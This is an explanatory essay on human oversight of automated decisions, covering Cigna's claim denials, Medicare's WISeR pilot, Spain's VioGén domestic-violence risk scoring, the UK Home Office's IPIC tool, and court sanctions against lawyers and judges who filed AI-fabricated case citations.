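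The remedy the plaintiffs want also suggests that the company is responsible. They have asked for a court order stopping Cigna from handling claims in this way and for the return of money it gained. A medical director could refuse to sign a batch, but couldn't change the list of procedures or hire the other doctors.

Individual doctors still bore some of the consequences. ProPublica published the names of three medical directors and the number of claims each had denied, and patients who search for them are likely to find the article among the first results. The doctors had more control than the people in Elish's moral crumple zones, since they knew they were signing denials without opening files. But they worked from the scorecards and queues that Cigna gave them. Suing Cigna doesn't settle how much blame the doctors deserve, but it makes it harder for the company to use their signatures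 as a defence.

The signature could also mislead patients. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name, which suggested that someone had considered his case. Dababneh's letter, also refusing a vitamin D test, came from "Cigna Healthcare". In her complaint, Dababneh takes the missing name as a sign that no doctor was really involved, but van Terheyden's letter shows that a doctor's name is little evidence that one was.

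### California's SB 1120

California's legislature responded to automated denials with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The state already required a health professional to make refusals on medical grounds. The new law explicitly bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. An insurer covered by the law couldn't avoid the ban by arguing, as Cigna did, that its software was too simple to count as AI.

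SB 1120 also requires the professional to consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. A medical director who sees only codes and approves 50 denials with a click hasn't done that. This requirement is more useful than a signature alone because it describes the work the signature is supposed to stand for.

SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per doctor, so a company could show the patient's history on the screen and still allow only seconds to read it. A fixed minimum would also have problems, because some claims are simple and doctors could leave a file open until the required time had passed. Regulators could instead ask for the kind of data that Cigna already kept on its scorecards, compare it with the length of the files, and inspect a sample of denials. European tests of genuine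 human involvement raise the same question of what the reviewer did. The law's reach is also limited, because federal law generally keeps states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

On 1 January 2026, Medicare began a six-year experiment in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a different company in each state. Doctors can ask for approval before treating a patient or have the claim reviewed afterwards, before Medicare pays. A mistaken refusal under PxDx left someone with a bill for care they had already received, while one under WISeR can also delay the care.

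The government has good reasons to examine these services. They cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Most of that went on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. Their average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says that WISeR leaves its coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies, and that licensed clinicians, not AI, must make any recommendation to refuse payment.

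But the companies earn more when Medicare pays for less. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, that the companies' pay is calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

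That penalty works only if patients appeal. Suppose that 5% appealed, as Cigna expected of its customers, and that 80% of them won. A company would lose its payment on four of every 100 denials and keep it on the other 96. Medicare patients may appeal more often, especially if they are waiting for treatment, but the penalty still misses wrong denials that nobody appeals. Paying the companies for accuracy on a random sample of decisions would give them a reason to avoid those errors too.

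Hanson reports that in the programme's first months, between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* described continuing problems in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and released about 1,000 pages in September. In the EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes that the records show widespread delays and denials, operational chaos and reports of patient harm. The EFF campaigns against the programme's use of AI, so its summary is not neutral, but CMS's own letters support the account of delays.

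Those letters don't establish that AI caused the problems. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the letters described technical failures and poor communication, and that the EFF also blamed a launch only six months after the announcement. A backlog can even mean that a company is waiting for clinicians to review requests. If CMS pressed companies to clear the backlog without more clinicians, one way to comply would be for clinicians to approve the AI's recommendations faster. Critics quoted by TechTarget doubt that requiring a clinician's review is enough protection, because clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to AI.

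WISeR has clearly reduced the number of treatments. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections for back pain and similar conditions fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. According to Neprash, the study can't yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask permission, which might discourage some doctors from requesting a treatment at all. Judging the reviewers would require CMS to publish how often clinicians rejected a recommendation to deny, how long they spent, and how many of the denied requests an independent doctor would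 have approved.

In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee backed an amendment to block funding for the WISeR pilot, and that November a group of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal it. The pilot launched anyway and was still operating in all six states in November 2026.

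## Police and immigration officials who confirm a computer's recommendation

Unlike Cigna's medical directors, who could refuse a claim without opening the patient's file, a Spanish police officer who assesses a report of domestic violence usually questions the woman in person. A computer turns the answers into a risk level, which the officer confirms or raises. That level determines how much police protection she gets.

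Spain's interior ministry, the Ministerio del Interior, launched this system, VioGén, in July 2007. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. VioGén is a statistical scoring system with fixed rules. The ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), specifies that VioGén uses no machine learning and that its cut-off points don't change with use. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments with it, covering over 831,500 women.

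The police don't have enough officers to guard everyone who reports abuse. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, told the New York Times for a 2024 investigation, republished by The Star, that about 20 new cases arrive in the province every day and that he could not protect every victim with his staff and budget. A police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

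### How a report of abuse becomes a risk level

*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) reports that the first assessment takes at least a couple of hours. At two hours each, Seville's 20 daily cases would take 40 hours of police time, not counting visits to neighbours or guard duty. The officer goes through a form with the woman and can also use police databases, witnesses and physical evidence. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, including whether the man had used a weapon, shown extreme jealousy or threatened suicide, and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave.

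The computer gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those that are present. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, gives the cut-off points for an earlier version of the form, which had a maximum total of about 77.

| Total points | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Up to 9.353 | Not appreciated ("negligible") |
| Up to 21.886 | Low |
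| Up to 34.715 | Medium |
| Up to 45.284 | High |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme |

The designers chose these numbers so that few women who would be attacked again would fall into the bottom level and most of the serious cases would land near the top. They also wanted the number of women at each level to be in proportion to the resources available to protect them. A woman's risk level therefore depended partly on how many women the police had the resources to protect.

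At the bottom level, a woman received the same information and emergency numbers as anyone else who reported a crime. At the low level, she mainly got follow-up calls. At higher levels, she got patrols near her home, access to a shelter and monitoring of the man's movements. In extreme cases, the police could guard her around the clock. The police also sent the result to the judge who would decide whether to grant a restraining order.

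Officers could raise the level if they knew something the form didn't capture, but they could not lower it. The rule makes sense because too little protection can lead to a death, while too much wastes police time. But each level carries compulsory protection measures, so an officer who disagrees with the computer can only add to the station's work. This may discourage officers in an overloaded station from raising the level, even if the software makes it easy.

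### Where the 95% figure comes from

Police officers using VioGén kept the computer's risk level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona. Critics of the system often repeat the figure without its date. In *AI that suggests solutions*, Sanz Gallardo (2026) credits it to the Eticas audit, which took it from Zurita Bayona's study. Zurita Bayona later contributed to the interior ministry's own book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018).

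Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024. The rate may have stayed the same for ten years, or the officials may have been repeating the old study. The ministry introduced new forms in 2016 and 2019, so the 2014 figure can't show how officers used either one.

Because officers kept the system's score in 95% of cases, Eticas concludes that they were delegating their judgment to it. That is possible, but a 5% override rate doesn't establish it. Suppose two police stations each assess 1,000 women, and officers at each raise 50 scores.

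| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that were too low | 50 | 150 |
| Scores that officers raised | 50 | 50 |
| Raised scores that had been too low | 50 | 10 |
| Women left with too low a score | 0 | 140 |

Both stations accepted 95% of the computer's scores. Station A's officers found every score that was too low, while Station B's officers missed almost all the scores that were too low and raised 40 that were already high enough. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate couldn't tell the stations apart.

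The 95% figure is also hard to interpret. Officers could not lower a score, so the figure includes any cases where they thought the score was too high. They had also answered the questions that produced the score. An officer who believed that a woman was in serious danger might already have marked more indicators as present, and would then have had no reason to change the result. An officer who agrees with VioGén is therefore partly agreeing with their own answers, unlike a radiologist who compares an AI reading with their own opinion of the same image.

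Catanzaro cites a 2017 study by VioGén's developers that put the system's "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. If someone picked one woman whose partner attacked her again and one whose partner didn't, the formula would give the first woman the higher score 66% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That makes VioGén a reasonable starting point, but it leaves many errors for officers to find. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

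Researchers would need to know what officers would have decided without the computer to detect automation bias. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the system's. It would be strong evidence of bias if officers repeatedly wrote down a "high" score and then accepted the computer's "low" one without learning anything new. Researchers could also give officers test files with deliberately wrong scores, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists.

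The ministry could also have specialists read a random sample of its existing files without seeing the risk level, mark the ones where evidence outside the form called for more protection, and count how often the officer had provided it. Records of later attacks would help but could mislead on their own, because if an officer raised a woman's score and the extra patrols kept her partner away, the case would look like a false alarm.

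Such a study should also compare busy and quiet periods. Eticas reports that officers seemed to rely on the scores more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but it has no data on how this affected women. If officers raised fewer scores on busy days in otherwise similar cases, lack of time would be a more likely cause than confidence in the formula.

Even an officer who thinks independently may be working from poor answers. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been assessed, and over 80% reported problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered while in shock after an attack, and 35% never learned their risk level. The women came from a survivors' network, so they may not be typical, but fear and shame are plausible reasons for incomplete answers. Luz, a woman from southern Spain, told the New York Times that she had repeatedly received a low score because she was afraid to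 tell local officers everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her level rose to extreme and the police guarded her around the clock. Her earlier scores were wrong because the officers were missing information, and comparing the form with the computer's total would not have revealed that.

### The review of 98 homicides

Between 2007 and the New York Times investigation in 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The interior ministry refused to disclose those women's risk levels, so the newspaper reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial body had published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, of whom 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

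Some later accounts combine the two totals. Sanz Gallardo, for instance, writes that 55 of 247 murdered women had received these scores, which would be 22%. This mistake makes VioGén look better than the evidence supports. The risk levels of 149 of the 247 women are unknown, so the true number could be from 55 to 204.

Despite the 56%, the scores seem to have had some predictive value. At the time of the investigation, about 83% of women with active cases were at the bottom two levels. If that share also held for earlier years, the other 17% accounted for 44% of the deaths, and their risk of being killed was almost four times that of women at the bottom two levels. The real difference in danger may have been larger, because women with higher scores also got more protection. The comparison is rough because the years don't match exactly.

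Homicide is also rare enough that any system with limited staff will miss some cases. The ministry calculates that partners killed about 0.03% of the women who had reported abuse, or 30 in every 100,000. On the same rough figures, 17 of those 30 women would be among the 83,000 with negligible or low scores. To guard all 17, the police would have to guard all 83,000, unless an officer noticed something the formula had missed. Catching such cases is the best reason for having a person review the score, and it requires officers with time to investigate.

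The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Both points are fair, and a score can't predict the behaviour of a man it didn't cover. The ministry also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. That drop is encouraging, but VioGén's contribution is hard to isolate because police training, laws and women's willingness to report also changed over those years, and leaving some women unassessed for comparison would have been unethical.

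The case of Lobna Hemid shows how a score can affect people who had no part in producing it. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack, and VioGén rated her at low risk. Neighbours who had heard her screams said the police never interviewed them. She obtained a restraining order, but her husband moved in less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told the police wouldn't act because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report. The threats and the broken order were new evidence that should have counted for more than the original score.

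### The 2020 judgment

In September 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the Guardia Civil, a Spanish national police force, in Sanlúcar la Mayor near Seville. Her husband had punched and choked her, and an object he threw had hit their three-year-old child. Her risk was rated "not appreciated". The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, and about a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

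Her family claimed compensation from the state. The Council of State, which advises the government, recommended rejecting the claim because it didn't consider the police assessment a cause of her death. One dissenting opinion took the opposite view, and on 30 September 2020 the National Court largely adopted its reasoning. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021), written by a judge on Spain's Supreme Court, reproduces much of the judgment.

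The court accepted that the officers had followed the formal steps of the protocol, but it faulted the assessment itself and what they did afterwards. A medical report recorded marks on González Escarraman's neck and a bruise under her eye. She had said her husband forced her to have sex, and an earlier complaint, later withdrawn, accused him of threatening her with a knife. His mother had seen the attack. The dissenting opinion criticised the officers for not looking for witnesses among the neighbours or checking the husband's past in the Dominican Republic, where he had been a police officer. According to González Escarraman, he had tried to kill his first wife there with his service weapon. A treaty allowed Spain to request his criminal record.

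The police also had a chance to correct the assessment. Five days after the complaint, the husband walked uninvited into a council office where staff were interviewing González Escarraman. The staff recorded that she turned pale, shook and could hardly speak. The Guardia Civil was in contact with that office six days before her death but left her risk level unchanged. The dissenting opinion argued that a proper investigation would have put her risk at high or extreme.

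The score entitled González Escarraman to only minimal police protection. The judge also cited it when refusing the restraining order, along with the couple's conflicting accounts and the husband's lack of a criminal record. A police score doesn't bind a judge, but Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, argues that the score was in practice the only basis for the refusal apart from what the couple had said. The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police, but relied on the result of their incomplete investigation.

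It is less clear whether the officers deferred to the computer. Del Pozo Pérez writes that VioGén produced a "low" score and that the officers reduced it to "not appreciated". If so, they wrongly overrode the computer, which is the opposite of automation bias. However, the court described a system that assigned the level automatically and allowed officers only to raise it. According to the dissenting opinion, the file contained no trace of the completed forms, so it is hard to tell whether the officers left out important facts or accepted a score that those facts contradicted. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* describes the judgment as compensation for a "calculation error", but the court criticized the police work, not the arithmetic.

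The state paid because Spanish law makes public bodies directly liable for harm caused by the way their services operate, even if those services operated normally. The family had to show that the harm was attributable to the state, that a causal link existed and that they had no legal duty to bear the loss. They didn't have to prove that a particular officer was negligent, as they might have under vicarious liability. They also didn't have to prove that a higher score would have saved her life, and the court accepted that nobody could know whether it would have. It was enough that the danger was foreseeable and the police had not taken precautions that might have prevented her death.

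The family also didn't need to show that the judge had made a mistake. Spain has a separate procedure for claims of judicial error, and they hadn't brought one. The court could therefore describe the judge's refusal as part of the chain of events without ruling on whether it was wrong.

The court ordered the interior ministry to pay €180,000. Courthouse News reports that this was €70,000 for each of the two children and €20,000 for each of González Escarraman's parents. The officers could have taken the injuries and the council's warnings into account, but only the ministry could have trained more specialists or reduced each officer's caseload. In 2017 the Guardia Civil had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, fewer than one per police station in the country.

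### VioGén 2

The ministry signed a new protocol in January 2025, and it took effect on 30 June. The main change is that VioGén 2 no longer has a "not appreciated" risk level, so every woman is now rated at low, medium, high or extreme risk. The ministry acknowledges that some women rated "not appreciated" later suffered serious attacks.

The new label changes little unless it brings more protection. Under the rules that applied to González Escarraman, the police had no deadline for reassessing a woman at the lowest risk level who had no restraining order. They must now reassess an active low-risk case within 90 days, or within 60 if court measures are in force. They can still close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force, but only after contacting the woman at least once and reassessing the risk.

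Officers must now also try to check the woman's account against other sources and leave as few answers as possible marked "don't know". They have up to 72 hours to complete the definitive first assessment, which gives them time to find a neighbour or read a medical report. They must tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and record that they did so. If the police had assessed Hemid this way, she or her lawyer would have had a better chance of pointing out what was missing.

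One provision deals directly with understaffing. Officers who can't provide all the compulsory protection measures in a case must record the problem in VioGén and tell whoever has the power to assign more people. This gives officers some protection from blame for a shortage they reported, and makes it harder for their superiors to say they didn't know. But it doesn't oblige those superiors to find more staff, and it covers the work of protecting women, not the time needed to assess them properly.

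The officer still makes the final decision, and can still raise the computer's score but not lower it. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) quotes officials who expect the extra information to produce more accurate predictions. Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as an attempt to restore officers' judgment but gives no results. The interior ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) reports figures for May 2026 using the four new levels, so simple comparisons with earlier years are misleading. The "not appreciated" score no longer exists, so an absence of deaths among women given that score would not show that the reform works. Better evidence would be a fall in repeat attacks among women with similar answers on the form, or a rise in the share of dangerous cases where officers raised the score.

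In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation to VioGén for the risk of homicide, which could automatically raise a woman's risk level. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create the system. The reform applied to every new assessment without relying on individual officers, who can correct for a weakness in the formula only in the cases they review.

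### When rejecting a recommendation takes more work

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC, short for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend which cases officials should deal with and what they should do next. Officials can accept recommendations with a click, but must write an explanation to reject some of them. The campaign group Privacy International complained about IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, in August 2025. The group fears that officials will simply approve what the computer recommends. The Home Office replies that IPIC is a rules-based tool for organising work and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

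It is reasonable to ask officials to explain rejections, since this discourages careless ones and can help the Home Office find faults in the tool. But a careless acceptance needs no explanation. If an official handles 60 recommendations a day and each written explanation takes three minutes, rejecting ten would add half an hour to the day, while accepting all 60 would add almost nothing. Like the people in the labelling experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, busy immigration officials may correct fewer errors when each correction takes extra work.

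When Spanish police raise a VioGén score, they commit themselves to more protection work. The extra work in IPIC comes from the way the Home Office designed the approval process, so the Home Office could remove it without hiring anyone. It could ask for a short reason whichever way an official decides, or let officials reject a recommendation by choosing from a list. Requiring a reason for every decision would take more time, and officials might paste in the same sentence each time, so it might be better to start by requiring reasons for only a random sample of acceptances.

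The Home Office could also test its claim that officials judge each case on its merits. For a few weeks, it could require a randomly chosen half of its officials to explain each rejected recommendation in writing and let the other half reject with a click. If the second group rejected noticeably more, the paperwork would be affecting decisions. Specialists could then review the extra rejections, since the override rate alone, as with VioGén, wouldn't show whether they were correct. What the person approving a recommendation actually did also matters under data protection law on automated decisions.

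## Lawyers and judges who sign documents containing AI errors

Lawyers have signed many documents citing cases that no court ever decided, even though they can usually check whether a case exists in about a minute. Language models predict what text is likely to come next, so they can produce a case name, date and page number in the right format for a decision that never happened. Lawyers and judges call these inventions hallucinations.

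### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Unlike the housing caseworker's click, which could mean several things, a lawyer's signature on a court filing has a meaning fixed in advance. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, a lawyer who presents a motion or other paper to a court certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law", to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief that a case exists is therefore not enough, because the lawyer must also have made a reasonable effort to check.

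The *Sanctions Order* in *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) explains who is responsible for a breach. In 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as "personal" and "nondelegable", and held that courts could penalise the signer but not the law firm. Since an amendment in 1993, courts must also hold the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. If a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side, ordinary carelessness isn't enough for a penalty, and judges disagree about whether the lawyer must have acted in actual bad faith.

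A lawyer may ask a colleague to look up the citations, but a lawyer who signs assuming this was done is still responsible if it wasn't. Otherwise everyone who handled a draft could rely on someone else, and no one would have to check it.

A lawyer also cannot delegate the duty to check citations to a tool. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Judge Failla held that even if the lawyer's explanation were true, he would have broken Rule 11 "by submitting cases without reading them".

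### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jackie Lacey sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim. In April 2025, her two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, submitted a ten-page brief about which of State Farm's internal documents she could see. The ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) includes the lawyers' sworn statements, which show how false citations got into the brief.

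Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial scheduled to start the day the brief was due. He used three AI tools, including Google's Gemini, to help prepare an outline, and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. An associate there wrote the draft and verified the cases he had found himself, but assumed Copeland had checked the ones in the outline. A K&L Gates partner read the draft and assumed someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland assumed the people writing the brief had checked them. He signed the brief, and his firm filed it.

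About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed special master for this part of the case, found the brief persuasive until he looked up its authorities. He emailed the lawyers about two citations he couldn't verify. They corrected those two and sent the brief back with about six other AI errors still in it. In an email, the associate thanked Wilner for catching the mistakes but did not mention AI.

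Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle". He threw out the brief, refused Lacey's requests about the documents and ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100 between them. He did not penalise the individual lawyers because he considered their admissions and apologies full and sincere. Lacey didn't have to pay anything, but she lost that part of her case through no fault of her own.

K&L Gates had argued that it deserved no penalty because it blocked its lawyers from using any AI tool until they were trained in it, none of them had used AI on this brief, and the firm had neither signed nor filed it. Wilner still found its lawyers' conduct "deeply troubling" because they had failed to check the research that Copeland sent them. Ellis George didn't cite an AI policy of its own. Copeland had recently come across one of the tools at a firm training session, and he knew from the state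 bar's guidance that he had to check its output.

Copeland also said he had been preparing for trial and rushing to meet the deadline, and the two firms said they had been exploring ways to save time "during a period of constrained resources". Wilner based his leniency on the lawyers' candour rather than their workload.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*

In July 2025, in an Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco penalised individual lawyers at Butler Snow but not the firm itself. The firm was defending a former head of the state's prison system against a claim by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Johnson's lawyers couldn't find five of the authorities cited in two of the firm's motions, and three Butler Snow lawyers confirmed that ChatGPT had made up the citations.

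William Cranford had drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, the partner Matthew Reeves, added the ChatGPT citations without checking them or saying where they came from. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added. The other supervisor, William Lunsford, led the practice group. Both motions carried his name, but he skimmed one and didn't read the other because of other work.

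Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look well researched and still be wrong. Its policy required them to get written permission to use AI for legal research and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he had broken the policy.

Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases. She thought a fine would be too weak, since courts had already fined many lawyers and others kept making the same mistake. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings, and Cranford could have found the problem with a spot check. Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. Manasco released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions, because neither had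 worked on the motions.

She released the firm because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct and had responded seriously when it happened. Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in its lawyers' earlier filings, and the 28 lawyers who did the work found no more fake citations. Anyone can still repeat such a check years after a filing, but a council can't check a social worker's AI notes against a recording that the developer has deleted.

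The legal basis for the penalties also helped Butler Snow. Both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She applied that test separately to each lawyer and to the firm. Under Rule 11, she would have had to start from the firm's joint responsibility. Wilner also had a discovery dispute before him, but he assessed what the lawyers at both firms had done together. K&L Gates had to pay even though its policy was at least as strict as Butler Snow's.

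Manasco seems to have treated Butler Snow generously in one respect. The firm's policy told lawyers what to do when they used AI, but Cranford didn't know that anyone had used it. A rule that someone must look up every citation before filing, whoever added it, would have caught the fakes, but the firm adopted one only afterwards. Its general counsel also told the court that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it. That gap does little to excuse Cranford, because he accepted that he was verifying the motions by signing them.

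EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* says the penalties may have been excessive and argues for a more calibrated approach. In *When AI Policies Fail*, the retired judge Artigliere (2025) points out that the firm was not under-resourced, as it had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020. Nobody checked the five citations even though the firm had enough money and staff.

### A law centre that was short of money

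The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) concerns an organisation with far fewer resources. Frederick Ayinde had challenged a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed his case. Haringey Law Centre, a charity with few staff and many cases, represented him. It engaged Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, who wrote and signed the grounds of his claim, which cited five cases that did not exist.

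The council's solicitor raised the problem with the law centre twice. The law centre asked Forey for copies of the cases but didn't receive any. It sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

In June 2025, two judges considered whether to take further action against Forey. She denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results. The judges thought that either she had deliberately cited fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but they didn't decide which.

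Their judgment requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against an authoritative source before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work. In a second case the judges heard alongside Ayinde's, a solicitor had relied on his client's research. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to nonexistent cases, and one fake decision carried the name of the judge dealing with the application.

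The judgment also requires the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers, the offices that barristers share, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets these obligations. At future hearings of this kind, lawyers can expect the court to ask whether their leaders have done so. This goes further than Manasco's ruling, which gave the firm credit for its policies but set no standard for other firms.

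The law centre's barrister asked the judges to bear in mind that the centre was an overstretched charity. The judges accepted this but said that in those circumstances it could be "all the more important that professional standards are maintained". They also noted that legal aid, public funding for people who can't afford a lawyer, had covered both the solicitor and the barrister in this case. They referred Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre, to his regulator because they were concerned about his inadequate response to the council's warnings and about whether he had made sure that Forey was competent to do the work.

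The judges gave slightly more weight to Forey's circumstances. If she had no access to paid legal databases, that was at most marginal mitigation, because the National Archives publishes judgments for free. But they decided not to start contempt proceedings against her, partly because she was so junior and apparently working beyond her competence in difficult conditions. Another reason was that proceedings against her alone couldn't have covered the conduct of the people who trained and supervised her. The judges asked her regulator to look into that supervision, which her chambers says was adequate.

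They cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had sent the "cosmetic errors" reply, because she had followed her supervisor's instructions throughout. Cranford had also followed his office's usual practice, but he was a qualified lawyer and had signed the motions.

A more recent American ruling suggests that a lack of time may reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over fake citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who acts in the local court alongside colleagues from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Accepting responsibility may have helped him as much as the late delivery did.

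### Two judges who withdrew their own orders

Judges can make the same mistake, and their orders bind people. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The opinion contained invented quotations and misstated earlier cases. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary order in a case brought by a teachers' union and others. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted a statute and relied on sworn statements by people who appeared nowhere in the record.

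Both judges withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. In October the judges explained the errors in letters to the head of the courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's instructions and the law school's rules. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order.

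Both judges normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a citation check. These two drafts went onto the public record before that review, and nobody had confirmed that it had taken place. In Biro's study, by contrast, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages but overlooked the errors. Neither judge's letter explains who released the draft or why nothing stopped it.

Judge Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and strengthened his review process. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff attach a printout of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts seem the more promising change, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist and anyone can see when the printouts are missing. A ban works only if staff obey it, and Neals's intern and the Butler Snow partner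 had both ignored existing rules. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought Neals would have done better to embrace the technology.

Rule 11 covers papers that people present to a court, so it didn't apply to either order. Both judges wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the intern or clerk. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had demanded the explanations, objected that a lawyer can't blame a paralegal for a bad brief and that judges' names go on their orders. His comparison is fair because, although the intern and the clerk were responsible for how they used AI, the judges were in charge of the process that let an unreviewed draft become a court order.

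Grassley also worried that a poor person without a lawyer might never have exposed such errors. In the cases described here, an opposing lawyer or a judge caught the fakes, usually within weeks. A family with an inaccurate social work record has no professional opponent checking it for mistakes. In the CorMedix case, the mistakes don't seem to have changed the result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that, in his corrected opinion, Neals again declined to dismiss the lawsuit.

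### Rulings in 2026

American courts have since imposed harsher penalties, some of which also affect clients. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer filed three documents containing fake cases, two of them after the court had demanded an explanation for the first. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against his client. The client lost the whole case because of its lawyer's work, without a decision on the merits of its defence. In October she ordered the lawyer, who had failed to check the filings, to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

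The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawyer who let other people file documents with his login, including papers he hadn't written, read or authorised. One brief still contained a line from the AI tool introducing a "more coherent version of the text". A judge found in August 2025 that the lawyer had abandoned duties under Rule 11 that he could not delegate. In June 2026 another judge granted further sanctions over later motions, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication.

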